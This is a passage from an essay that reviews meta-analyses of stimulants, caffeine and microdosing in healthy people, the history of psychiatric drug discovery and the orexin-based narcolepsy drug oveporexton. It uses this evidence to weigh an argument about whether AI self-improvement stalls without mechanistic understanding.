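Roberts and colleagues found no significant effect of dextroamphetamine and concluded that researchers could probably drop it from the search for enhancers. Yet its average effect, 0.21, is the same as methylphenidate's. Results varied far more across the dextroamphetamine trials, so the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.06 to 0.47. Roberts and colleagues also tested whether each drug's effect was reliably smaller than 0.2 in either direction, and could not show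 this for dextroamphetamine. The lack of evidence for an effect therefore doesn't establish that the drug has none.

The evidence for a small effect is much stronger for modafinil. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combines 19 single-dose trials in people who were not short of sleep and reports a Hedges' g (an SMD corrected for small samples) of 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.15. Doubling the dose from 100 to 200 milligrams made no significant difference. The effect also did not differ between kinds of ability, which suggests that the 0.28 for updating in the table may be partly due to chance.

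Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015) checked more closely for bias in the published record in an earlier meta-analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*. They pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with 1,409 participants. The effect relative to the spread of scores on placebo (SMD) was 0.20 for inhibitory control, 0.13 for working memory, 0.20 for memory tested within half an hour of learning, and 0.45 for memory tested an hour to a week later.

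Publication bias arises when studies with striking results reach journals more often than studies that found nothing. Chance should scatter the results of small studies evenly around the true effect, so the scatter is lopsided if small studies with weak results are missing. Ilieva and colleagues used a standard correction that removes the most extreme positive results, re-estimates the centre, and then restores those results along with their mirror images. The estimated effect on working memory fell to 0.06 and the effect on short-term memory to 0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. The estimate for delayed memory fell from 0.45 to 0.26, and the estimate for inhibitory control did not change.

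The correction for delayed memory may be too large. The six largest results all came from one laboratory, which tested only men, used low doses and often waited longer before the memory test. Those differences, rather than missing studies, could explain the lopsided scatter. Ten of the eleven results on delayed memory came from amphetamine, which leaves an unresolved conflict with the table above, where Roberts and colleagues found a recall effect of −0.10 for that drug. Their figure came from only three studies and mixed short delays with long ones. Roberts and colleagues found no significant publication bias for modafinil or methylphenidate, but they had to leave out 22 papers that did not report usable numbers, and many of those had found no effect.

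A small effect can still be useful. Ilieva and colleagues point out that the gains are about as large as those from physical exercise, and that a small gain could determine whether someone passes an entrance exam. If everyone gained 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people scoring at least two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%. But this calculation assumes that the best performers gain as much as everyone else, and Ilieva and colleagues cite several studies in which the best performers did worse on stimulants.

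### Caffeine, microdoses and a mock exam

Recent work on caffeine found an effect in the same range. *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 trials with 250 healthy people aged 20 or younger and found an SMD of 0.41, enough to move an average participant to about the 66th percentile. The SMD was 0.55 for speed and 0.21 for accuracy, though the difference fell just short of significance. In ten of the 14 trials, participants had gone without caffeine for at least 12 hours beforehand, so some of the benefit for regular users may have been relief from withdrawal.

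Some people try to think better by microdosing, which means taking a psychedelic such as LSD or psilocybin in doses too small to cause noticeable psychedelic effects. *Effects of psychedelic microdosing on cognitive functions* (2025) combines 14 studies with 1,614 participants. It reports worse cognitive control, which is the ability to direct one's own thinking towards a goal, and no detectable effect on anything else.

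Laboratory tasks differ greatly from the work that users want help with, so Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave students something closer to it in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*. Seventy-five undergraduates had 35 minutes to study four short texts, on subjects such as naval warfare and Norse settlements, and sat a 60-question exam the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only a placebo. The researchers expected the drug to raise marks because it had helped memory in earlier trials. The groups' average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, respectively, and did not differ significantly.

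The trial is too small to support the claim in that paper's title. The reported averages and standard errors imply that students who took the drug before the exam scored about 0.4 standard deviations above the placebo group, a difference as large as methylphenidate's effect on recall. With about 25 students in each group, the true difference could be anything from slightly negative to very large. A Bayesian analysis in the paper favours no effect, but settling the question would take a trial several times larger.

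### Rested and sleep-deprived people

The evidence for stimulants is better in people who have not slept. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven trials in military personnel, some of whom had been awake for about 72 hours during US Navy SEAL training. Caffeine improved vigilance by 0.73 standard deviations, complex thinking by 0.54, and military tasks such as shooting and obstacle courses by 0.45. Repantis and colleagues note that most of the positive results for modafinil also come from sleep-deprived people.

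An SMD of 0.73 moves an average soldier to the 77th percentile of equally exhausted soldiers, not rested ones. In one of the trials, caffeine kept vigilance close to its level after a normal night's sleep. Such repair requires only that the drug push the brain back towards a state in which it already works well.

Fisher's model gives a reason why repair should be easier than enhancement. In the model, a random change is more likely to help the further a system is from its optimum. A drug is not a random change, so the model is only an analogy here, but it shows how the same drug could help a tired brain a lot and a rested one very little, even if the experimenter understands both equally well.

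The difference between rested and sleep-deprived people is less clear for caffeine than for modafinil. Niu and colleagues found that caffeine improved attention by 0.55 in rested young people, with a confidence interval that overlaps widely with the one for exhausted soldiers. The participants, tests and doses also differed. A fair comparison would require giving the same people the same drug and the same test, once after sleep and once without it.

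### More effort, lower quality

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested whether stimulants help with problems that call for a strategy. They used the knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

An obvious method is to take the items with the most value per kilogram first, skipping any that no longer fit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, one item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 13, and two others weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth 10 each. The obvious method takes the 6-kilogram item and then has no room for either of the others, so the total is 13. Taking the other two instead gives the best total, 20. Bowman and colleagues rated difficulty by how many items someone must place correctly before the obvious method can complete the best selection. That number is one in this example, and it ranged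 from zero to four in the experiment.

In a double-blind crossover trial, 40 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 made four laboratory visits at least a week apart. At each visit they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil, or a placebo. They then attempted eight problems twice, each with 10 or 12 items, and had up to four minutes per attempt. They found the best answer in about half of all attempts.

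The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, participants spent nearly as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones when taking a placebo. They moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt on methylphenidate, and seven more on dextroamphetamine, than on placebo. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were in the same direction but were not significant.

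Despite the extra work, the chance of finding the best answer did not change significantly, and the value of the knapsacks fell slightly but significantly. The average gain in value per move, which Bowman and colleagues used to measure the quality of effort, fell on all three drugs by about as much as if the problems had been 1.5 points harder on the difficulty scale. Participants' first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing less systematically.

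People who scored above average on placebo tended to score below average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between people's relative standing on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Luck cannot easily explain this, because high scorers who had merely been lucky would tend to fall back towards the average the next time, but not below it.

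Still, these results come from one experiment with 40 people. Oddly, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, and vice versa, even though the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The evidence is stronger for the fall in the average quality of effort than for the reversal.

Bowman and colleagues set no formal hypotheses because the earlier evidence was so erratic. From how the drugs work, however, they expected that more dopamine would raise motivation, more noradrenaline would increase effort, and more effort would improve results. Effort did increase, but results did not improve. The researchers knew which molecules the drugs affect and roughly how those molecules influence motivation, but not how a brain finds a good strategy for a hard problem. This supports part of the argument about AI, since partial knowledge of a mechanism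 led competent researchers to a wrong prediction.

It gives less support to the claim that improvement is impossible without such knowledge. Someone with no theory who scored the knapsacks would have rejected the drugs as enhancers for this task, while someone who scored only the time and effort people put in would have kept them. Measuring the result they cared about protected the researchers from their mistake. Standard laboratory tests would not have done so, because neither participants' scores on four such tests nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect their knapsacks.

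In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), 39 male players took two doses of a stimulant or placebo and played 15-minute games against a computer. According to Repantis and colleagues' summary, players on each of the three drugs thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time, but did better than on placebo when the analysis disregarded the time limit. In *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play*, published by the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, David Nutt, a former president of the college, attributed such benefits to reduced fatigue. Longer thought seems to have helped in chess but not in the knapsack task, so whether stimulants reduce the quality of thinking may depend on the task.

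### Why the effects might be small

In these trials, the substances produced only small gains in rested people, and there was no sign of the "intelligence knobs" that Chiang doubted. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, which reviews the chess results and their implications, finds that smart drugs have no general effect and that their effects differ by drug and dose. Ignorance of the brain is only one of several possible reasons for the small gains.

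Hardly anyone has searched blindly for cognitive enhancers. The trials in this section cover three prescription stimulants, caffeine and two psychedelics. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* notes that some of the drugs people now take as enhancers were developed to treat dementia and other neurological disorders. In Fisher's model, blind search took hundreds of tries to make much progress, even with only 100 traits. Trials of six substances, most of them chosen for some other purpose, are therefore not a fair test of what a long blind search could find.

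Another possible explanation is a ceiling effect, where a test is too easy to show improvement. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug had no effect on cognition, but participants had already scored at or near the maximum on the attention tests. Ilieva and colleagues found no sign that easy tests explained the small average benefits they found, although few of their studies used such tests. A ceiling effect cannot explain the knapsack results either, since participants got half the problems wrong.

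The brain itself may limit how much enhancers can help healthy people. Many researchers think that performance rises with dopamine up to a point and then falls, which would explain why stimulants sometimes help weak performers and harm strong ones. If healthy people are already near the top of that curve, perhaps because of natural selection, a drug that raises dopamine would help them little, and a complete theory of the brain would explain this limit without removing it.

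A pill is also imprecise, because it reaches the whole brain through the blood. Even a pharmacologist who knew exactly which connections to strengthen for a better memory could not use it to strengthen only those. This limit is one of access, and it does not carry over to AI, because a program that can write to a model's weights can change any one of them by any amount.

To separate ignorance from these other causes, researchers would need to compare enhancers they understand well with enhancers they understand poorly. Caffeine and modafinil allow a crude comparison. Caffeine blocks receptors for adenosine, a chemical that damps down brain activity, and this part of its action is much better understood than modafinil's. Its measured effect is also larger (0.41 against 0.12), but the figures come from different age groups and different tests. Nor did understanding the mechanism produce caffeine's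 effect, since people drank coffee to stay alert for centuries before anyone discovered adenosine receptors.

The stimulant trials provide almost no evidence on whether gains compound, because nearly all of them test a single dose. Ilieva and colleagues excluded the only study of repeated doses they found, and Roberts and colleagues used only the first day's data from longer trials. The little evidence on longer use is discouraging. Microdosing had the same effects whether it lasted one day or 42. *Sleep deprivation*, a review of the effects of sleep loss and its treatments, reports that taking 300 to 450 milligrams of caffeine every day does not make people more alert, even when they are rested, and may leave them sleepier than placebo would after more than three nights of short sleep.

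Taking the same drug again, however, is closer to running the optimising compiler a second time than to another round of self-improvement. In a real second round, people whose thinking a drug had improved would use that advantage to find a better drug, then test whether the better drug made the next one easier to find. None of these trials tried this.

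## How psychiatric drugs were found, and what knowing the mechanism added

Drugs have done much more for psychiatric patients than for healthy people. In the argument about AI, the accidental discovery of most psychiatric drugs serves as evidence that progress without understanding depends on luck. The history allows a rough test of that idea, because researchers eventually worked out what many of these drugs do in the brain. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, much better drugs should have followed.

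### Four discoveries

Lithium was the first of these drugs to be discovered. In the 1940s, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that uric acid, a waste product in urine, played a part in manic depression. According to Steven Paul's *The Curious History of Drug Discovery in Psychiatry* (2021), Cade injected animals with patients' urine and found by chance that a lithium salt of uric acid made urea, also found in urine, less toxic. To check whether the lithium was responsible, he tried lithium carbonate with urea, and the animals became very calm. He took lithium himself to find a suitable dose, then gave it to patients with dramatic success. US regulators approved it in 1970, 21 years after he published the result. Researchers have since linked lithium to several of the brain's signalling systems and to changes in gene activity, but they still don't agree on which of these effects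 calms mania.

Chlorpromazine, the first modern antipsychotic, began as an aid to surgery. Henri Laborit, a French navy surgeon, was looking for antihistamines that would dampen the body's reaction to an operation. Chlorpromazine lowered patients' temperature and reduced stress, and Laborit noticed that it also made them calm. Hospitals at the time used ice baths to quieten psychotic patients, and he suggested that the drug might do the same chemically. In 1952, the psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker reported that it worked on its own in psychosis. Over the next two decades, pharmacologists established that chlorpromazine blocks dopamine receptors, and its main effect probably has nothing to do with histamine.

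After the Second World War, drug companies bought surplus hydrazine, which had powered German V-2 rockets, and used it to make tuberculosis drugs, including iproniazid. *Role of serendipity in the discovery of classical antidepressant drugs* (López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in 1952, doctors at a New York hospital were surprised to see tuberculosis patients on iproniazid gain energy, become more sociable and even want to leave the hospital. Most doctors treated this as a side effect. In 1957, the psychiatrist Nathan Kline and his colleagues reported on 24 patients without tuberculosis, 17 with severely inhibited schizophrenia and seven with depression, and found that 70% improved greatly. They had no placebo group, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the drug. Within a year, more than 400,000 people had taken iproniazid for depression. It left the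 US market in 1961 after reports of jaundice and kidney damage.

Imipramine resulted from a failed attempt to copy chlorpromazine. The Swiss company Geigy went back to old compounds that it had tried to develop as dyes, antihistamines and sleeping pills, hoping that one might have a psychiatric use. In 1956, the psychiatrist Roland Kuhn tested a related compound, imipramine, which has the same side chain as chlorpromazine, on psychotic patients. It did not treat their psychosis, and some patients who had switched from chlorpromazine became dangerously agitated. But three patients with psychotic depression improved markedly within a few weeks. Kuhn gave the drug to 37 more depressed patients and presented his results in Zurich in 1957. During the 1960s, researchers found that imipramine stops neurons from reabsorbing noradrenaline and serotonin, which leaves more of both chemicals between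 cells.

Iproniazid differs from the other three because part of its mechanism was already known. In 1952, five years before Kline's report, biochemists knew that it blocked monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. But nobody had connected this enzyme with depression, so nobody used this knowledge to predict that the drug would lift mood. Kline did have a clue from animal research, since he knew that iproniazid stopped another drug, reserpine, from immobilising mice.

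### How much was accident

In 2006, the psychiatrist Thomas Ban sorted twelve lucky discoveries by the kind of luck involved. In six cases, researchers found one thing while looking for another: chlorpromazine, imipramine, LSD, penicillin, the early tranquilliser meprobamate and a purple dye made from aniline. With lithium and two older sedatives, potassium bromide and chloral hydrate, a false theory led to a drug that worked. Iproniazid and sildenafil (Viagra) proved valuable for something other than their original purpose. Ban attributed the discovery of chlordiazepoxide, the first benzodiazepine (the family that includes Valium), to sheer luck. Because he chose all twelve cases as examples of serendipity, we can't tell from his list how common such accidents are.

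*The role of serendipity in the discovery of the clinical effects* (López-Muñoz, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) separates two steps that Ban's sorting combines. A researcher first notices an effect, often in animals, and then someone establishes that the drug helps patients. Either step can be an accident, meaning that it produces something nobody was looking for.

Few psychiatric drugs owe both their first medical use and their psychiatric use to accident. One example is valproic acid, an industrial solvent. In 1963, the French researcher Georges Carraz dissolved various compounds in it to test them against seizures. Every solution worked, which suggested that the solvent itself was preventing the seizures. Doctors then gave valproic acid and a closely related compound to people with epilepsy and noticed that the patients' moods also became steadier.

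The usual pattern was a chance observation followed by deliberate testing. López-Muñoz and colleagues say chlorpromazine, imipramine, lithium and iproniazid's family of drugs were found this way. Kuhn was not looking for an antidepressant when his first three patients improved on imipramine, but he was when he treated the next 37. Sometimes the deliberate work came first and the chance observation followed. Chemists developed barbiturates as sleeping pills, and in 1912 Alfred Hauptmann, a young hospital doctor kept awake by his patients' seizures, gave them one called phenobarbital. Their seizures became rarer by day as well as by night.

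Haloperidol, an antipsychotic from the late 1950s, was not discovered by accident under this definition. Heavy amphetamine use could cause hallucinations and delusions like those of paranoid schizophrenia. Paul Janssen, who ran a Belgian drug company, reasoned that a drug that blocked these effects might also treat schizophrenia. His chemists made 438 related compounds and looked for ones that calmed rats on amphetamine. The 45th was haloperidol, which was about 50 times as potent as chlorpromazine.

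Janssen did not know which receptor haloperidol acted on, or why blocking it would reduce delusions, although López-Muñoz and colleagues call his work a model of rational discovery. His advantage was a test that he could run on hundreds of compounds. Much like the searches discussed earlier that depend on a trustworthy score, his shows how much can be achieved without knowing the mechanism. It also shows the danger of scoring the wrong thing, because potency determines the dose a patient needs, not how much the patient improves. When Stefan Leucht and colleagues compared fifteen antipsychotics in *The Lancet* in 2013, the standardized mean difference against placebo was 0.45 for haloperidol and 0.38 for chlorpromazine.

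The definition also explains a disagreement about chlordiazepoxide, whose discovery Ban attributed to luck but López-Muñoz and colleagues class as non-accidental. According to Paul, the chemist Leo Sternbach was told to produce a rival to meprobamate. His first compounds failed and his employer moved him to antibiotics, but he had one last compound tested, and it relaxed laboratory and zoo animals remarkably well. The discovery was sought, because he was looking for a tranquilliser. But nothing he knew about the brain gave him reason to expect this compound to work when the others had not, and it took researchers more than 15 years to find the drug's receptor.

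The argument about AI depends more on whether researchers could have predicted a drug's effect from an understanding of the brain than on whether they were looking for that effect. By that standard, haloperidol and chlordiazepoxide belong with the drugs found by accident. López-Muñoz and colleagues are right that luck alone led to very few discoveries, but the other factors they credit are mostly careful observation and systematic testing, which don't require understanding the mechanism.

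### Antidepressants since the 1950s

The share of discoveries that count as accidental depends on whether one counts drugs or families of drugs. In their 2022 paper, López-Muñoz and colleagues applied their scheme to 25 older antidepressants and found that only three began with an accident: imipramine, iproniazid and mianserin. Mianserin was a potential treatment for asthma, migraine and hay fever until a 1969 study in Ireland found that it improved some people's mood. Researchers developed the other 22 drugs (88%) deliberately. But most of the 22 were chemical variations on imipramine or blocked the same enzyme as iproniazid, and both families started with a chance observation.

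Since then, most new drugs have come from deliberate design. In *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues (2025) class 17 newer antidepressants as products of deliberate research, with two exceptions.

Fluoxetine (Prozac) is the best-known designed antidepressant, and its development did depend on knowing a mechanism. Once researchers knew that imipramine blocks the reabsorption of serotonin, a team that included the pharmacologist Ray Fuller and the biochemist David Wong looked for a molecule that would do only that, hoping to avoid the heart damage that imipramine and related drugs can cause. They started from an antihistamine with some effect on reabsorption, made 55 variants of a related structure, and in 1972 identified fluoxetine as the most potent and selective. But knowing the mechanism did not let them predict whom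 the drug would help. Paul notes that fluoxetine had little effect in its first trials, in psychosis and severe depression, and was later found to help people with milder symptoms.

One of the two exceptions is moclobemide, which chemists made while looking for a drug to lower blood fats. It failed at that but turned out to block monoamine oxidase in rats, so its makers developed it as an antidepressant.

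Doctors had used ketamine as an anaesthetic since 1970, and López-Muñoz and colleagues trace the discovery of its antidepressant effect to people who took it illegally. A small trial in 2000 found that a low dose improved depression within 72 hours, whereas most antidepressants take weeks. In 2019, US and European regulators approved a form of it for depression that had not responded to other drugs. Ketamine acts mainly on a receptor for glutamate, while nearly all the designed antidepressants act on serotonin, noradrenaline or dopamine, the chemicals that drugs found by accident in the 1950s had pointed researchers to. So for several decades, designers mostly refined earlier accidental discoveries, and one of the few real departures was also found by accident.

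Some designed drugs did work in new ways. Agomelatine was designed to imitate melatonin, a hormone that helps set the body clock, because depression often disturbs daily rhythms. It reached patients in Europe in 2009, but its US development ended in 2011 and no similar drug has followed. Paul gives a more encouraging example, brexanolone, which treats postnatal depression. The level of a steroid called allopregnanolone drops sharply after childbirth, and brexanolone restores it. The drug works, but patients have to receive it through a drip for 60 hours.

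### Two readings of the same history

Paul's summary of the field supports both sides. He says that researchers found most psychiatric drugs by serendipity, which he also calls "astute empiricism", and typically worked out the mechanism 10 to 20 years after a drug was introduced. This fits the argument that self-improvement stalls without mechanistic understanding, because people who did not understand the brain had to wait for a lucky observation.

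But Paul also says that knowing the mechanisms led to new drugs with only modest benefits over the first generation. He puts the effect of current antidepressants at about 0.3 standard deviations, which means the average treated patient does better than about 62% of patients on placebo. López-Muñoz and colleagues say that imipramine's family is as effective as any antidepressant that has appeared since. The newer drugs are, however, safer and have fewer side effects, which matters a great deal to patients and was the aim of fluoxetine's designers.

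Pharmacologists can partly explain clozapine's effectiveness but cannot reproduce it. A Swiss company first made the drug in 1959 while looking for more drugs with imipramine's three-ring structure. It treated psychosis without the stiffness and involuntary movements that other antipsychotics cause. Pharmacologists attribute this to clozapine blocking dopamine more weakly and one type of serotonin receptor more strongly, and companies have designed a long series of drugs on that principle. Many are safer than clozapine, which can cause a fatal loss of white blood cells, but according to Paul none is as effective. In the comparison by Leucht and colleagues, clozapine had a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.88, and the next best drug reached 0.66.

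A defender of the argument can reply that these researchers understood receptors but not the brain. Someone can know that a drug blocks a dopamine receptor without knowing how networks of neurons form a belief, or why less dopamine signalling makes a delusion fade. Paul says we know in exquisite detail how neurons signal to one another, but little about what causes psychiatric illness. AI researchers have a similar gap in their understanding, even with gradients.

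The reply is plausible, but if decades of detailed work on receptors and signalling do not count as understanding, the standard is very high, and partial progress in interpretability might not help AI much either. The reply also risks being circular. If knowledge counts as understanding only once it has produced a much better drug, no historical case could show that understanding failed to help.

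The accidental drugs also count against the claim that blind search always yields small gains. Clozapine's SMD of 0.88 means the average patient taking it does better than about 81% of those on placebo, whereas the stimulants typically produced SMDs of 0.1 to 0.2 in trials of healthy people. Lithium remains a core treatment for bipolar disorder more than 75 years after Cade's experiments. These large effects were all in people who were ill, which fits the earlier observation that repair is easier than enhancement. They also come from drugs that stayed in use, and nobody has counted the compounds that doctors tried and abandoned.

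Each discovery made others possible. Chlorpromazine led to imipramine, which led to fluoxetine by way of research on serotonin. Much of the later understanding also came from the drugs found by accident, because pharmacologists learned what dopamine and serotonin do partly by studying what these drugs changed. Progress could therefore start before anyone understood the mechanisms. But the benefit to the average depressed patient has barely grown in more than 60 years, which looks a lot like a stall. Knowledge of mechanisms was increasing during that time, so ignorance of receptors cannot have been the cause. Ignorance at a deeper level than receptors might have been, as might the growing cost of trials, the difficulty of measuring mood, or the grouping of what may be several different illnesses under one diagnosis.

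### Narcolepsy, where understanding paid off

Narcolepsy type 1 provides the strongest case for the value of understanding a mechanism. People with this illness fall asleep during the day and have attacks of cataplexy, a sudden muscle weakness that laughter or strong emotion can set off. In 1998, two research groups discovered orexin, a chemical messenger that keeps the brain awake. Within about two years, researchers had found that dogs with a defective orexin receptor have narcolepsy and that people with the illness have lost most of the brain cells that make orexin.

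This gave drug designers an unusually clear goal. Orexin acts on two receptors. *Short‐Term Efficacy and Safety of Oral Selective Orexin‐2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* (Ali, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second is particularly important for staying awake. Animals without it have severe sleep problems resembling narcolepsy. The Japanese company Takeda developed oveporexton, a pill that activates the second receptor in place of the missing orexin. The US drug regulator, the FDA, approved it in August 2026 as the first medicine to act directly on the cause of the illness.

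The main measure in the trials was the Maintenance of Wakefulness Test, which times how long patients can stay awake in a dark, quiet room and averages the result over four sessions. MedCity News' *Takeda Is Waking Up the Narcolepsy Market With First-in-Class Drug* (2025) gives 20 minutes or more as the normal range. Patients in the two final trials started at about five minutes.

*The First Light* (Plazzi) reports on 168 patients who took one of two doses of oveporexton or a placebo twice a day for 12 weeks. *The Radiant Light* (Cai and Dauvilliers) reports on another 105, who took the higher dose or a placebo. The higher dose raised the average to 21.8 minutes in one trial and 24.6 in the other, while the placebo average stayed at 4.5 minutes or less.

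Modafinil is a natural comparison because doctors have prescribed it for narcolepsy since the 1990s even though, according to an older US label, *PROVIGIL® (modafinil) Tablets*, the precise way it promotes wakefulness "is unknown". In one of the large trials before its US approval, patients on 200 milligrams a day improved from 6.1 to 8.3 minutes on the same test, while those on placebo fell from 6.0 to 5.4, a gain over placebo of 2.8 minutes. Doubling the dose did not increase the gain. In a study of 75 patients, Broughton, Fleming and colleagues found that they stayed awake 40% longer on 200 milligrams than on placebo and 54% longer on 400, with no significant difference between the doses.

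The table also includes the two best results for older drugs from Jiang and Gu's (2026) meta-analysis, *Comparative efficacy, safety, and dosing convenience of wake-promoting agents and sodium oxybate*. Neither drug acts on the orexin system.

| Drug | Gain over placebo on the Maintenance of Wakefulness Test (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Oveporexton, 2 mg twice a day (105-patient trial) | 20.1 |
| Oveporexton, 2 mg twice a day (168-patient trial) | 17.2 |
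| Oveporexton, 1 mg twice a day (168-patient trial) | 13.8 |
| Low-sodium oxybate | 11.8 |
| Solriamfetol, 300 mg a day | 10.5 |
| Modafinil, 200 mg a day | 2.8 |

Oveporexton's gain at the higher dose is six or seven times modafinil's, but less than twice that of the best older drugs. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate trials. The oveporexton trials admitted only people with type 1, while many of the older ones also included people with type 2, who do not have cataplexy. Some older trials ended each session after 20 minutes instead of 40, which can understate a large gain, though modafinil's average of 8.3 minutes was far below either limit. The figure for low-sodium oxybate comes from a two-week trial in which patients already taking the drug either continued or switched to placebo, and Jiang and Gu warn that this design can exaggerate a drug's effect.

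Oveporexton also treats more of the illness than modafinil does. *New Phase 3 Data on Oveporexton for Narcolepsy Type 1* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the typical weekly number of cataplexy attacks, which are episodes of sudden muscle weakness, fell by 79% to 89% on the drug and by 28% to 39% on placebo. Loss of orexin causes both sleepiness and cataplexy, so restoring it should help with both, whereas a drug that simply stimulated the brain would not obviously prevent muscle weakness. The result is therefore good evidence that the researchers had found the real cause. Side effects at the higher dose included insomnia in 60% of patients, usually for less than a week, and more frequent urination in 58%.

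This success is another case of repair, so it is weak evidence about improving healthy brains, which already make their own orexin. The drug's designers could also aim for the wakefulness of an ordinary person, while someone trying to improve a healthy memory has no working example to copy.

The drug's designers knew which signal was missing, which receptor normally detects it and what happens to animals that lack that receptor. They did not need to understand the brain as a whole or know how a waking brain produces thought. One correct piece of causal knowledge can therefore be enough for a large gain. This makes understanding look more useful than the history of antidepressants suggests, and complete understanding look less necessary. Even so, it took 28 years to get from the discovery of orexin to an approved drug.

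### When the mechanism is not enough

Ali and colleagues report that Takeda's first orexin pill, TAK-994, improved wakefulness and reduced cataplexy, as the theory predicted, but also damaged patients' livers. Takeda stopped the trial so early that only 41 of the 73 participants had a wakefulness result at eight weeks. Because it understood orexin, the company knew which receptor to activate, but it did not know what a particular molecule would do elsewhere in the body. It discovered the liver damage by testing the drug, and then tried a different molecule.

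Other failures cast doubt on the mechanism itself. Emraclidine, a schizophrenia drug, made the M4 receptor more responsive to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Researchers had good reason to think this would calm overactive dopamine signalling without blocking dopamine receptors. In November 2024, the drug's owner, AbbVie, announced that it had not done significantly better than placebo in either of two mid-stage trials. Patients on placebo improved considerably, so the trials may have missed a modest effect, but the company had expected a clear one based on the mechanism.

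Two months earlier, in September 2024, US regulators had approved a schizophrenia treatment based on a related drug, xanomeline, which activates M4 and a similar receptor called M1. In the 1990s, researchers testing xanomeline for memory loss in Alzheimer's disease noticed by chance that it reduced patients' hallucinations and delusions. It also caused severe nausea and other side effects outside the brain. Karuna Therapeutics, which Paul was running when he gave his account of the field, made xanomeline tolerable by combining it with a second drug that blocks the same receptors but hardly enters the brain. Finding this combination took fairly simple knowledge of how xanomeline works.

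Single cases like these can support almost any view, so several researchers have counted drugs across all of medicine. Target-based discovery starts with a molecule that researchers believe is involved in a disease and looks for a drug that acts on it. Effect-based discovery, usually called phenotypic screening, tests compounds on cells or animals and keeps those that produce the desired change, as Janssen did with haloperidol. In 2011, David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined drugs that US regulators had approved between 1999 and 2008. Of the 50 small-molecule drugs that worked in a new way, 28 came from effect-based discovery and 17 from target-based discovery. Among drugs that followed an existing mechanism, target-based discovery produced many more than effect-based discovery did. This fits the history of antidepressants, in which researchers found the first drugs in the families through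 observation and then used knowledge of the mechanism to develop more.

A later count by Jörg Eder and colleagues found the opposite, attributing 78 of the 113 drugs with new mechanisms approved between 1999 and 2013 to target-based discovery. Their count covered five more years, used a narrower definition of phenotypic screening, and included antibodies and other biological drugs, which nearly always start from a target. Neither count includes the projects that failed. If companies ran five target-based projects for every effect-based one, even 78 of the 113 approved drugs would suggest that knowing the target made success less likely. The two studies therefore show that both methods can produce new kinds of drug, but not which is more efficient.

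Research on genetic evidence avoids this problem because it includes failed drug programmes. Some people inherit a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active. If they also get a disease more or less often than others, a drug that acts on that protein is more likely to affect the disease. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues compared drug programmes with and without such genetic evidence and found that those with it were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval.

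Genetic evidence shows that changing a particular part changes the outcome, often without explaining why. Its value in drug development suggests that knowing where to intervene can raise the success rate considerably even when the steps in between remain unclear. Most drug programmes with genetic support would still fail, and psychiatry has had less of this evidence to use than most of medicine. Narcolepsy type 1 is caused by one missing signal, but the inherited risk of schizophrenia or depression is spread over hundreds of genetic variants, nearly all of which have tiny effects.

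## Large gains from breeding, nutrition and schooling without knowledge of the brain

Stimulants might do little for healthy people because evolution has adjusted the brain over millions of years, and a simple change that made people cleverer without drawbacks would probably have spread long ago. If so, stimulants would do little even if we understood the brain well, and the drug trials are weak evidence about whether an AI needs to understand its own weights.

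### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument. He called it Algernon's Law, after the mouse in the story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence fades. In May 1997, Carl Feynman put the law this way on a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits with technology: "All simple major enhancements of human intelligence are net evolutionary disadvantages." Yudkowsky (1997) replied in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* that he meant it as a rule of thumb with exceptions, like Murphy's law.

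Greater intelligence could leave a person with fewer descendants for several reasons. Smarter people might lose interest in having children. Their brains might need more energy than our ancestors could find, or require a head too big for the birth canal. Yudkowsky mainly emphasized a trade-off, in which strengthening one ability takes resources from the others. In his example, part of the brain searches ahead through possible moves, with two options at each step. Looking ten steps ahead takes about 1,000 neurons, and another thousand extend the search by only one step. If those extra neurons come from a second ability, the first improves by a tenth and the second is lost entirely.

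Yudkowsky's later explanation, that people cannot see how their own brains work, could also be true. But the two explanations have different implications for AI, because today's models have no evolutionary history.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, both then at Oxford University, turned this idea into a test for proposed enhancements, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved to have it? An enhancement is more promising if that question can be answered, and Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer.

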